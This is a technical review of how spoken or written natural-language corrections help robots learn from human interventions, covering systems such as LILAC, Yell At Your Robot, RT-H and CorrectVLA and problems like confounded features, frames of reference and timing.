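# Natural-language corrections as carriers of the reason for an intervention

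## What an intervention log records and what it leaves out

Learning from interventions trains robots and software agents while they work. A person watches the agent carry out a task and intervenes by stopping, overriding or redirecting it when something goes wrong. An algorithm then uses what the person did to change how the agent behaves later. The algorithm usually learns from an action-only log, which records what the agent observed, what it did and what the person did instead, but no words. A smaller body of work adds language corrections, which are comments the person says or types about the agent's behaviour in order to change it. The argument for including them is that a person can make the same movement for quite different reasons.

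A robot arm is carrying a mug low across a table, on a route that passes an open laptop. A person lifts the arm about fifteen centimetres, holds it there until the mug is past the laptop, and lets go. The person may have wanted to keep the mug from clipping the corner of the screen, to avoid a colleague's hand resting beside the keyboard, or to keep the base of the mug out of a puddle of clear water that the robot's camera does not detect. The recorded motion is equally consistent with all three reasons.

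The possible reasons for the correction predict different behavior once the scene changes. Suppose that the next day the laptop is at the other end of the table, the colleague has gone home and the water has dried. A robot that had learned to protect the laptop would lift the mug at the laptop's new position, while one that had learned to avoid hands or the puddle would stay low all the way. If the laptop were then removed and a hand put in the path, only the hand-avoiding robot of these three should lift the mug. A robot that had merely copied the motion would probably lift the mug in the same place as the day before, even though the table there is now bare.

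The form the mistake takes in the robot depends on what the algorithm learns. Some methods train a policy, a function that takes the agent's current observation and returns an action. The most general robot policies at present are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. If a VLA trains on the lifted mug, the lift becomes one more set of images paired with actions. Anything the network learns about laptops or hands is spread across its weights, where nobody can easily read it.

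Other methods learn a reward, which is a score for behaviour that the robot then tries to maximise. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, which are properties of the situation that can matter to the person, such as the distance to an obstacle. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write it as R(s) = θᵀφ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and θ lists their weights.

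An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose the low route keeps the mug 2 cm from both the laptop and the hand, the lifted route keeps it 14 cm from both, and the lift adds 20 cm of travel at a penalty of 0.2 points per centimetre. With a weight of 1 on laptop distance and 0 on hand distance, the low route scores 2 and the lifted route scores 14 − 4 = 10. The scores are the same if all the weight is on the hand or if it is split equally. If the hand is then removed, so that its feature adds nothing to either route, the laptop weights still favour lifting, 10 to 2, but the hand weights favour the low route, 0 to −4.

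### When to step in, and what to do

An intervention involves two choices, whether to step in and what corrective action to take. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the first with a gating function, which gives the probability of stepping in based on the recent sequence of states and actions, and the second with a human policy, which gives the corrective action. An action-only log records the corrective action in full but usually records at most a time stamp for the decision to step in.

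In *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a driver supervised a partly trained driving policy. When the driver judged that the car had entered an unsafe region, they took the wheel, steered back to safety and returned control. The method added only these recoveries to the training data, as pairs of what the policy observed and what the driver did, and then retrained the policy on the enlarged set. It also stored one number about the moment of takeover, the amount by which an ensemble of networks disagreed about the right action. That number measures the learner's uncertainty, so the log still has no record of why the driver took over.

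The method still worked well. In simulation, its policies left the road and hit other cars less often than those from two standard alternatives. But the task was to weave between parked cars, and the policy's input was seven numbers: the car's position, heading and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles. These cover nearly everything the driver could have been reacting to. Someone who intervenes while a robot works at a kitchen table could be reacting to many more things.

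Methods for current VLAs keep much the same record. The correction dataset in *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a method for two-handed manipulation, contains the observations and executed actions from the takeover. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes how LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, collects corrections. The operator presses a key or a foot pedal to take over, and by default the software saves only the stretches under human control, with one task sentence such as "Fold the T-shirt". It discards the seconds before the takeover unless the operator sets an option to keep them.

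According to Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026), the library's datasets used to hold exactly one sentence per episode, but an optional new column can now store a user's interjection at the exact frame where it occurred. That column could hold the reason for an intervention. However, the tool described in Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline* fills such columns afterwards by running a vision-language model over the video. For the mug, such a model might well produce "avoid the laptop", but it has no way to detect the puddle, which never appeared on camera.

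Even when a log keeps everything around a takeover, the moment of takeover does not reliably show when something went wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded about 200,000 steps as eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good in states where people stepped in as in states where they did not. People took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed, so a takeover can come later than the problem that led to it. A takeover can also come before an error. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that previews the robot's planned motion in an extended-reality display so that the operator can take over before an expected error. The recording may then contain no error, although the system restores some of the context by keeping the robot's unexecuted plan with the correction.

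The corrective action is noisy too. In the same eight-person study, the corrections scored worse than the demonstrations people gave, and the fully trained policy often used a different solution, such as grasping from the left where the person had grasped from the right. So a learner that treats every detail of a correction as deliberate will infer too much from it. For example, a height of fifteen centimetres may be twice what the person thought necessary.

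*Physical AI* recommends that intervention records include what triggered the takeover and what the correction was for, because a protective withdrawal and a recovery that finishes the task are different lessons. The lifted mug could be either, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the person.

### Confounded, missing and unobserved features

How much the answer must contain depends on why the learner cannot access the reason, which can happen in three quite different ways.

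Confounded features are ones the agent can observe but which vary together in the data, so the log cannot show which one mattered. The laptop and the hand are confounded because lifting the mug takes it away from both. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its distance from the table edge, the length of its path and its posture. The researchers tested a scene with a cup beside the laptop, where only the laptop needed avoiding. Every model they trained on movements of the arm learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they held the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model recovered something close to the true preference. The researchers produced the training movements themselves, so the result shows what such data can contain, not what ordinary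 users would supply. For confounded features, language only has to pick out the one that mattered, and "the laptop, not the cup" is enough. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method that pairs a push with a sentence, likewise found that physical corrections alone could not separate avoiding an obstacle from making progress towards the goal.

Collecting more recordings helps if the new ones vary the features separately, but Merker and colleagues describe a case where it fails. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends, for each feature, on the product of how much the person cares about the feature and how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. If either is near zero, so is the product. Someone busy keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at many different distances, and the data will look just like those of someone who does not care about the distance. Merker and colleagues'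 robot therefore says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

A missing feature appears in the agent's sensor data but not among the features it learns with. The laptop example comes from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), in which a robot carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes its arm away. The robot's raw data include the laptop's position, but its reward has no term for distance from the laptop, so no weighting of the existing terms can explain the push. The method estimates how well the existing features explain the correction. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks the person to guide its arm several times from above the laptop outwards, and it learns a new feature from those movements.

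A correction has to name something, and the robot has to turn that name into a quantity it can compute. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that language is better for indicating which features matter, because a single demonstration is consistent with many sets of features, while demonstrations are better for conveying how much each feature matters. Conditions raise the same difficulty. Ngui and colleagues also tried a rule under which the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The 2020 method takes no information about whether a cup is open, and it learned the same avoidance for open and closed cups.

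An unobserved feature is one the person knows about but the agent's sensors do not capture, like the clear water. In Kelly and colleagues' notation, the expert acts on the full state and the learner receives only an observation of it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a simulated example in which the expert chooses its joint movements partly by its torso orientation, which the imitator cannot observe. Correlations between the imitator's observations and the expert's actions can then be spurious. In the mug case, the learner would most likely attribute the lift to the laptop, the most conspicuous thing nearby.

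*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden variables that the expert can see, which it treats as privileged information, from those the expert cannot see either, which act as noise. The expert can put only the privileged kind into words, and a correction that does so adds a fact that cannot be recovered from the log. The robot cannot check that fact, however. If someone says "There's water next to the laptop" and the table is later wiped, the camera will detect neither the water nor its removal.

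The same reason can fall under any of these headings, depending on the robot. If the robot tracks its distance to both the laptop and the hand, protecting the laptop is confounded with protecting the hand. If the robot's reward has no laptop term, the reason is missing, and if the laptop is outside the camera's view, the reason is unobserved.

### The parts of a correction

A complete correction might be, "Lift the mug ten centimetres higher when the laptop is open, because the mug could hit the screen." People rarely talk like this, but the example is useful because it has every part a correction can have, including a stated reason, which explains what prompted the correction rather than what to do next.

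| Utterance | Command | Object | Direction or amount | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | lift | the mug | ten centimetres higher | when the laptop is open | the mug could hit the screen |
| "Up" | implied | – | up | – | – |
| "Away from the laptop" | implied | the laptop, as a landmark | away | – | hinted at |
| "The laptop is open" | – | the laptop | – | as a bare fact | hinted at |

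"Up" adds nothing to the lift, since the log already records the direction. "Away from the laptop" identifies the laptop, rather than the hand, as the thing to avoid. It also allows a sideways detour, which the lift alone would not suggest, but it doesn't specify how far is far enough or whether a closed laptop counts. "The laptop is open" gives no instruction, so a listener has to work out that the open screen is in the mug's way, but a robot that could do this would know what to check for next time. A precise correction can also lack a reason. One in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) reads "forward a little, down a little, 2.6–2.8 s", which specifies only direction, rough amount and timing.

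Whether the missing reason matters depends on how long the agent will be on its own. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions, which name an action to take, with descriptions, which give the value of a feature. In its simulations, a listener picks mushrooms whose reward is a weighted sum of features such as colour. When the listener had to choose only once, instructions earned the highest possible average reward, 1.75. Over a longer run of unfamiliar patches, descriptions did better, because the recommended mushroom was often not there and the listener had to guess. "Up" is an instruction in this sense, suited to this table today. But each description in the simulation came with an exact number (blue is worth −2, say) whose meaning speaker and listener already shared. "The laptop is open" comes with no number, so the agent has to get the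 weight from somewhere else, possibly from the lift.

People often volunteer more than the fact that a robot made an error, but not always. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of how people reacted to a robot's errors outside the laboratory, counted 135 spoken sentences about the errors. Of these, 66.4% contained more than the fact that an error had occurred, and people volunteered such information for 58.14% of the errors. This information need not be a reason, so the share of errors that came with a reason is probably smaller. The first reaction took 19 seconds on average, with a wide spread, so the robot may already be doing something else when a remark arrives. A stated reason can also be wrong, as when someone blames the laptop although they intervened because of a colleague's hand.

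## Corrections that say what to do next: LILAC and Yell At Your Robot

LILAC (2023) and Yell At Your Robot (2024) are robot-arm systems that people correct by speaking while the robot works. The corrections are nearly always commands, such as "to the right" or "open the gripper wider", and neither system treats a stated reason differently from any other words. In LILAC, a command changes what a joystick does until the user cancels it. Yell At Your Robot carries out the command and saves it as training data, so that the robot can later produce the same command without help.

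### How a sentence changes the joystick

LILAC is for people who steer a robot arm by joystick. A joystick has two axes, but a gripper can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so ordinary controllers make the user switch between modes, which is tiring. LILAC, introduced in *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), builds on LILA, an earlier system that learns from demonstrations what the two joystick axes should do for a given instruction. LILA accepts only one instruction per task, so a user who gets stuck cannot change it.

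Their main example is "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf". At first, pressing the stick down brings the gripper to the book, and after the grasp, holding it up and left carries the book to the shelf. But small errors build up on the way, and the book arrives crooked. The user says "tilt down a little bit", and pressing left now rotates the gripper, so the user can straighten the book and push it in. Between the sentence and the new controls, LILAC does the following:

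1. It puts the new utterance on top of a stack and uses only the top one.
2. It replaces the utterance with the most similar one in its training data, so that a small change of wording does not cause an unexpected motion.
3. It asks GPT-3, a language model, whether the utterance depends on the scene. The answer is a number α, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. A small network combines the utterance with the state of the scene (the arm's joint angles, the gripper's pose and the position of every object) if α = 1, or with a fixed vector if α = 0.
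5. The network outputs a matrix B with six rows and two columns. The robot's movement is then a = Bz, where z is the position of the stick.

When the problem is solved, the user presses a button, which takes the correction off the stack and brings back the earlier controls.

As a made-up example, suppose that under the book instruction the first column of the matrix B is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), where the first three entries are movement forwards, sideways and upwards and the last three are rotations. Pushing the stick along its first axis then moves the gripper forwards and up at once. After "to the right", the column might be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the same push moves the gripper straight sideways. After "tilt down a little bit", it might be (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the push only tilts the gripper. The user's hand controls how far the gripper moves, so the system doesn't have to work out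 how much "a little bit" is.

Demonstrations contain the robot's movements but no stick positions, so the researchers trained a second network to compress each six-number movement into two numbers. They adjusted both networks until B times those two numbers reproduced the movement. After training, they discarded the second network, and the user supplied the two numbers with the stick.

Step 3 separates utterances about the scene from utterances about the arm's own motion. The system can follow "towards the blue marker" only if it knows where the marker is, but it can follow "tilt down" in any scene. Counting the objects that an utterance names can't reliably separate the two kinds, because "no, the blue!" refers to an object without naming it. Cui and colleagues therefore wrote a short prompt with examples for GPT-3, giving themselves ten minutes and five held-out utterances to check it on.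 The separation saves data because the network needs only one demonstration of "to the left", rather than several in different scenes to learn that the objects don't matter. Some corrections fall between the two kinds. Karamcheti, Palleti and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy for Robotic Manipulation with Language Corrections*, describe an earlier version in which α could also be 0.5, and whose corrections included "lower the bowl" and "tilt the cup", which need some knowledge of the scene.

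This saving can leave out the reason for a correction. If a person says "up" because the mug is about to hit the laptop, α is 0, and the laptop's position has no effect on the new controls. For the training data, the researchers replayed demonstrations of whole tasks and started corrections from randomly chosen points, so those corrections were not responses to mistakes.

### The LILAC user study

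Twelve university students, four of whom had steered a robot remotely before, each used LILAC and two comparison systems on a Franka Emika Panda arm. One comparison system was LILA, which takes no corrections, and the other was an imitation policy that received the instruction and then acted alone. Each student did three of five desk tasks twice with each system. The tasks ranged from throwing away a crumpled piece of paper to sliding a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare. All three systems learned from the same 50 task demonstrations, and the researchers spent less than two hours recording corrections for LILAC.

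LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage of the tasks. Its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant (p < 0.05) for grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task, but not for reaching the object. Students also rated LILAC significantly higher on six of seven survey questions, including ease of use. The imitation policy sometimes failed badly, for example by knocking over the cup it should have poured from.

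It is less clear how much of this comes from language. Neither comparison system let the user adjust one direction at a time, and some participants used LILAC mostly for that. They left the task controls early and did most of the work in correction mode, moving along one axis after another, so for them voice was a convenient way to switch modes. In an earlier study of five people, Karamcheti and colleagues compared LILAC with ordinary mode-switching control. LILAC's success rate was only slightly higher and the users' ratings were mixed, though stick movements were much jerkier with ordinary control. Three of the five had steered robots before, which may have favored ordinary control.

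### Spoken corrections as training labels

A LILAC user has to repeat a correction each time the same problem comes up. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) wanted the robot to need fewer corrections over time. Their two-armed robot works on its own, and a person speaks only to correct it.

The robot runs two policies linked by language. The high-level policy takes up to four recent images from each of four cameras, spaced a second apart, and chooses a short instruction such as "pick up the bag". The low-level policy takes that instruction, the current images and the arms' joint positions, and outputs the joint movements. The high-level policy chooses an instruction every four seconds, about the average length of one skill.

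Both policies learned from demonstrations in which operators said what they were about to do, then did it by remote control. They pressed one foot pedal to mark an ordinary instruction and another to mark a correction. The researchers cut out the stretch before each correction, because a policy trained on it might learn the mistake as well as the recovery. They also ran the partly trained robot, noted which corrections the operators wished they could give, and recorded demonstrations of those too. The low-level policy could therefore carry out "move the left arm towards me" before any user asked for it.

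To intervene, the user says "stop" (or "pardon") and then the correction. The correction replaces the high-level policy's instruction, and the low-level policy acts on it directly. The system also stores the user's sentence with the images from that moment and the two seconds before it. Later, the researchers retrain the high-level policy on the original data plus these pairs, with the user's sentence as the correct output for those images. The low-level policy's weights do not change during this stage. Shi and colleagues compare the procedure to HG-DAgger, except that the person takes over choosing the instruction instead of steering the robot. OLAF, an earlier system, instead turned a spoken correction into new target actions after the attempt.

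The researchers tested the robot on three tasks: packing a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag; scooping ingredients into a bag to make trail mix; and wiping twelve gummy sweets off a plate. Each result comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Success before corrections, by stage | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, nobody speaking | Correction segments (relative to original data) |
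|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing (1, 2, 3 items) | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points | 2,028 (4.8%) |
| Trail mix (1, 2, 3 ingredients) | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points | 292 (4.2%) |
| Plate cleaning (pick up plate and sponge, remove sweets) | 85%, 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points | 348 (10.8%) |

The gains are given as ranges because they differ from stage to stage. With 20 trials, a gain of 15 percentage points is three more successes, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The gain in bag packing is less likely to be due to chance, since the robot never packed all three items before the corrections and did so in at least a fifth of trials after retraining. This improvement took two or three rounds of spoken corrections and no further remote control of the arms.

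Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely issued a correction, although its training data contained many. Afterwards it gave instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again, and "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. A fixed script of the best instruction sequence did up to 30 points worse than the original policy, which suggests that reacting to mistakes matters a good deal. Even with a person giving live corrections, the robot fell well short of perfect success and did not do much better than it did with the retrained policy. Shi and colleagues concluded that the low-level policy had become the limit, because a correct instruction doesn't help if the robot cannot carry it out.

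### What the label keeps

One of the corrections in *Yell At Your Robot* is "use the sponge to open the bag wider". It names a tool, an object and a result. It also implies the reason, which is that the opening was too narrow for something. A person who heard it once might later use a rolled-up cloth to hold open a paper sack.

The robot's high-level policy learned something narrower. Its training example pairs a few seconds of images with that sentence, and retraining makes the sentence more likely when similar images come up. When the robot runs, the policy picks the most probable command from those in its dataset and passes it on whole. The method doesn't measure the width of the opening or represent "too narrow" as a condition that could also apply to another container. A bag that looks similar but is already open wide enough might well trigger the same command. The evaluations used the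 same three tasks that the corrections came from, so they don't show how far the learned behaviour would generalize. OopsieRecover, a later method, adds the further step of extracting a rule that applies elsewhere.

The wording of the commands still matters. When Shi and colleagues replaced each instruction with an arbitrary code number, performance fell and the output was sometimes unreasonable. They attribute this to the policy's ability to share what it learns between similar sentences, which matters with over a thousand distinct commands in the bag-packing data. But similarity between commands, such as "move left" and "go a bit to the left", gives the policy no account of the situations that call for them.

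"Move a bit to the left" gives only a direction, as "up" did for the mug, but in this system it may be nearly as useful as the sentence about the sponge. If the gripper is visibly to the right of the pen each time someone says it, the images already show the reason, and the policy only needs to learn to say "left" in such scenes. The same goes for "wipe the right side" when the remaining sweets are in view. The method is weaker when the images don't show the reason. For example, a user could say "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag". If that request were stored as a label, the policy would learn that the images called for more M&M's, although the real reason was one person's taste.

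Corrections can work well without giving a reason, as the Google DeepMind robot model RT-H shows. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a single network to predict a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then an action that fits it. They computed the phrases automatically from the arm's recorded motion, which gave over 2,500 combinations. A person can type a different phrase while the robot works, and retraining then updates mainly the phrase prediction. With 30 correction episodes for each of eight tasks, this clearly improved the model. The success rate of a comparison model, RT-2, fell from 25% to 13% after training on the same number of remote-control corrections.

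A phrase computed from motion cannot contain anything the motion does not, so the advantage of phrases over remote control cannot come from extra information about the person. Belkhale and colleagues attribute it to the robot's own policy producing the movements in response to the phrase, which made them resemble its earlier training data. Corrections by remote control were probably too different from that data. A rise in success after spoken corrections is therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned why people gave them.

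### Whose right

Robots have to link words to the objects, directions and moments they refer to, which is known as grounding. Grounding a direction can go wrong even when the command is short and clear. For example, the person correcting how the robot moves the mug might sit across the table, facing the robot, with the laptop on the robot's right. If the person says "to the right" and means their own right, they want the mug moved away from the laptop. A robot that uses its own right moves the mug towards the laptop.

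Linguists call the viewpoint behind such a word its frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) gives the example of a ball that is to the left of a car for a woman looking at it, but on the car's own right side. Languages also differ in how they transfer a speaker's directions to an object. English reverses only front and back, Hausa keeps all the speaker's directions unchanged, and Tamil reverses both front and back and left and right.

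People often leave the frame unstated. In *Reference-Based Manipulation*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) had twelve people arrange objects in virtual reality by speech and gesture. A hidden operator carried out the requests, so the participants did not have to adapt to a clumsy system. Among the operations that referred to an object, a person or the surroundings, 19.8% left the frame unstated, as in "move it to the right", and the researchers could not determine which frame was meant in 10.2%. Participants also switched frames from one sentence to the next without signalling it. In *Spatial references and perspective in natural language instructions for collaborative manipulation*, Li, Scalise and colleagues (2016) studied how people tell a partner which object to pick up from a table. Only about 42% of the instructions contained a viewpoint-independent spatial reference, and how accurately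 people followed an instruction depended strongly on the perspective it used.

LILAC's design assumes that "no, to the left!" refers to the user's own fixed frame, but in the study some users meant "rotate" and "tilt" from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's. Some of these errors are easy to correct because the joystick moves both ways along each axis, so a user who finds left and right swapped can push the other way. That would not help someone sitting at the side of the table, whose left and right might be the robot's forwards and backwards.

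Repair is not so easy when the robot acts alone. Commands to the two-armed robot included "turn your right gripper towards me". "Your" shows whose gripper is meant, but "towards me" depends on where the speaker is, and the policy receives only images, joint positions and the instruction. The command will probably work for someone standing where the operators stood when they recorded the data. If it fails, the user may say something else, and the system could store both sentences as correct answers for nearly the same images.

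Developers can set a convention for left and right in advance. The training text for the robot model in *Mind to Hand* (2025) defines them as the left and right sides of the camera image. This makes the data consistent, but users have to know where the camera is. A model also may not switch viewpoints when asked. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) found that RoboBrain2.5, a spatial-reasoning model, used the camera's viewpoint by default, while people often meant the viewpoint of the object, such as the right of a chair as seen by someone sitting in it. Explaining the conversion in the prompt did not reliably help, so the team wrote a separate procedure for it.

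A correction that names a landmark often avoids the problem. "Away from the laptop" points the same way from every seat at the table.

### Which moment

A spoken correction usually comes after the behavior it refers to. By the time someone says "open the gripper wider", the gripper may have closed without grasping anything and moved on, in which case the correction fits images from a few seconds earlier better than the current ones.

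*Yell At Your Robot* deals with this in two ways. The speaker says "stop" first, which halts the robot, so the correction applies to a scene that is no longer changing. The system also saves the two seconds before the intervention to allow for the speaker's reaction time. Two seconds may be about right for an operator watching closely, but it is much too short for reactions as slow as the 19-second average in the study outside the laboratory. A label paired with the wrong images would teach the robot to open its gripper when there is nothing to grasp.

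Users can also correct a robot before it makes a mistake. Users of the trail-mix robot sometimes told it to change the angle of the scoop before it poured, because they could see that the nuts would land on the table. The stored images then show no spill and don't record the user's prediction, though in this case the angle of the scoop is visible and may be enough to learn from.

The end of a correction needs marking as well. LILAC gives the user a button for this. RT-H prompts the user at regular intervals to continue with the typed phrase, replace it or hand control back. Its developers first considered having people label recorded motions by hand, but the labellers often marked the change from one skill to the next at the wrong point and misjudged directions because of the camera angle. They made these errors even without the time pressure of a live correction.

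Some utterances refer to an earlier state. In the study by He and colleagues, 14.8% of the referring operations did so, as in "return the three boxes to their initial positions", and ten of the twelve participants did this at least once. LILAC interprets each utterance by itself, so it cannot make sense of "undo that" or "no, the other way", as Cui and colleagues note. The two-armed robot's low-level policy receives only the current images, so it has no record of where anything was before.

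### Steering VLAs with words

Both systems depended on policies that their developers had trained for a handful of tasks. Much of the work since then has started from a general VLA that already accepts instructions and examined which instructions to give it, because simply stating what you want may not work best.

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, found that two instructions with similar meanings can produce very different behaviour from the same VLA. They therefore kept the VLA frozen and trained a second model to give it instructions during the task, much as the high-level policy did in *Yell At Your Robot*. The labels came from a different source, though. A language model rewrote each sequence of instructions 16 ways without changing the task, the VLA tried them all, and the sequence with the best results became the training data. A person's sensible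 correction can therefore produce worse results than a paraphrase of it, and when a correction fails, one cannot tell from the log whether the advice was bad or the VLA responded poorly to the phrasing.

They also trained the system to keep the original instruction when it predicted that a new one would do harm. In simulated cases where intervening made things worse, the system intervened 38.9% of the time before they calibrated this prediction and 9.3% afterwards. On a real arm, the rate fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. Overall success in simulation was 76.0% with the calibrated version, compared with 70.9% when the system always supplied new instructions. The calibration's guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those used to set it. Timing also remains a problem, because a VLA plans a short run of movements at a time and a new instruction takes effect only when it plans the next one.

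The division into two levels still seems useful, and some evidence supports Shi and colleagues' view of where the limit lies. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) replaced the VLA in a simulated two-level system with a scripted controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly. The system then completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. The script used simulator information that a real robot would lack, so this result is closer to an upper bound than a prediction of real-world performance.

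Real VLAs are a long way from that controller when the command is about how to move. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by five VLAs on a simulated arm and repeated each one three times from the same starting position, once with a new random seed and no correction, once with a correction written for that failure, and once with the correction's advice reversed. For the three general-purpose models, the plain retry succeeded in 28.2% of cases, the correction in 12.8% and the reversed correction in 11.8%. The retry had an advantage because the corrected runs kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between good and reversed advice doesn't have this problem, and it showed no clear difference for any of the five models.

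Park and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the training data, where one sentence usually covers a whole episode of approaching, grasping and lifting. They wrote a separate sentence describing the movement in each segment and retrained the models. The arm then moved further in the stated direction under a correction than under its reverse in about 84% of episodes. For models trained without the new sentences, the figure was about 53%, where chance is 50%. RT-H and the two-armed robot had similar sentences from the beginning. However, task success did not consistently improve.

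Their hardest test was close to the case of the clear water beside the laptop. They put a transparent barrier that did not show up in the images on one side of a carrot, and added to the instruction that there was a barrier and that the arm should approach from the open side. The instruction thus contained both a command and the reason for it, which was an unobserved feature. No model approached from the open side, including those retrained on the new sentences. In every successful attempt, the gripper had passed over the barrier. The test covers one simulated arm and short pick-and-place tasks, and the new training sentences mainly described directions of movement, with very few about which side to approach from.

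## One sentence applied to a fixed policy: CorrectVLA

When Park and colleagues wrote advice into a VLA's instruction, good advice and reversed advice worked about equally well. In CorrectVLA, the method introduced in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, a person watches a video of a failed attempt and writes one sentence of correction. Software turns the sentence into a short extra movement and adds it to the VLA's own actions on later attempts, so the method does not rely on the VLA to interpret the correction. The VLA's weights stay frozen, and it does the rest of the task by itself.

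The method is meant for a familiar failure. After a change in camera position or table height, a VLA often still approaches, grasps and carries in the right order, but grasps a few centimetres too shallowly. The researchers first tried to find out how many failures are of this kind.

### Four kinds of failure

CorrectVLA tested two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with objects such as bowls and drawers. Both models had already trained on 40 other LIBERO tasks, so the instructions were new to them but some of the scenes were not. The 90 tasks use 74 distinct instructions. For each model, one annotator gave one of four labels to every instruction with at least one failed attempt, producing 133 labels in total, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5.

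| Failure mode | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Asked for "the middle bowl" of a row on the table, the robot takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, the robot takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | The arm goes to the correct drawer but gets stuck there |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | The robot finishes the first step and abandons the second |

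The largest group resembles the left-and-right problem because the robot and the person use different frames of reference for "middle". The distinction between the top two rows depends on the instruction's wording. Taking the wrong bowl counts as misunderstanding if the instruction identifies the bowl by position, and as a perception failure if it names the object directly. The two models' percentages are very close, but the models trained on the same 40 tasks and the same person labelled both.

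According to the CorrectVLA paper, a sentence can repair only execution misalignment, because CorrectVLA uses it only to adjust the policy's actions briefly. A VLA's action is seven numbers: movement along three axes, rotation about three axes, and the gripper. CorrectVLA adds something to one or more of these numbers for a moment. If the arm is already heading for the right drawer, a short push downwards may bring it to a position from which the policy can finish. If the arm is heading for the wrong bowl, the policy will probably return to that bowl after the push, when it processes the next images. Extra downward movement can't direct the policy to the other bowl or make it fold a shirt.

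The error must also recur at about the same time and with about the same size in every attempt, because the same push will be applied to all of them. The person must also be able to judge the direction, size and timing from the video.

The boundary is partly an assumption, because in simulation the researchers wrote corrections only for tasks that the annotator had labelled execution misalignment. They did not test whether an early push towards the right bowl would sometimes make the policy pick it up.

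### From a sentence to a push

Suppose the person writes "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, breaks this into four parts:

- the dimension, z, which is the vertical axis
- the sign, −1, for down
- the size, "more"
- the time window, from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds

Each size term corresponds to a range, given as fractions of the largest step the robot's controller accepts: 0.3 to 0.5 for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1.0 for "much". GPT-5 mini picks a number within the range. The push starts from zero at 1.0 seconds, rises to its full size and returns to zero at 2.0 seconds. For example, if the model picks 0.6, the sign is negative and the push peaks halfway, the push is −0.6 at 1.5 seconds and −0.3 at 1.25 and 1.75 seconds. If the policy's own vertical action at 1.5 seconds is −0.2, the robot carries out −0.8.

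The push in this example lasts one second and adds about as much descent as 0.3 seconds at full speed. After that the policy acts alone. A sentence can have up to five clauses, though most had one or two, and the pushes from clauses about the same axis add together.

A person who writes the sentence afterwards, instead of shouting it, can state the window in seconds. Nobody then has to guess the person's reaction time, as Shi and colleagues did when they saved the two seconds before each spoken correction.

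### How much is "a little"?

In ordinary usage, "to the right" is ambiguous, whereas "a little" is vague, because people agree on what it means but not on how much still counts as a little. However, according to *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), researchers in human-robot interaction use "ambiguous" and "vague" inconsistently.

CorrectVLA assigns vague words fixed numerical ranges. It treats "a little" as "slightly", which means 0.3 to 0.5. The researchers chose the ranges after a few trials in simulation and expect them to differ between robots. The person never gives a distance, and the software doesn't calculate one. The largest push in the range for "more" is 60% larger than the smallest, a difference that could easily determine whether a grasp succeeds.

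Other systems let the scale depend on the conversation. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 18 older adults adjusted a robot by voice while it carried out assistive tasks. A bare "go slower" halved the speed. For "slightly slower" or "much harder", a language model chose the factor with the help of a few examples, and no single change could exceed a factor of three. If someone said "Go faster" and then "A little bit more", the model could use the previous exchange to make a second, smaller increase. The robot also told the person what it was about to change, or asked a question if the remark was unclear. This feedback makes a bad first guess easy to correct, because the person can speak again. In CorrectVLA, the person finds out whether "more" was enough only by watching another attempt.

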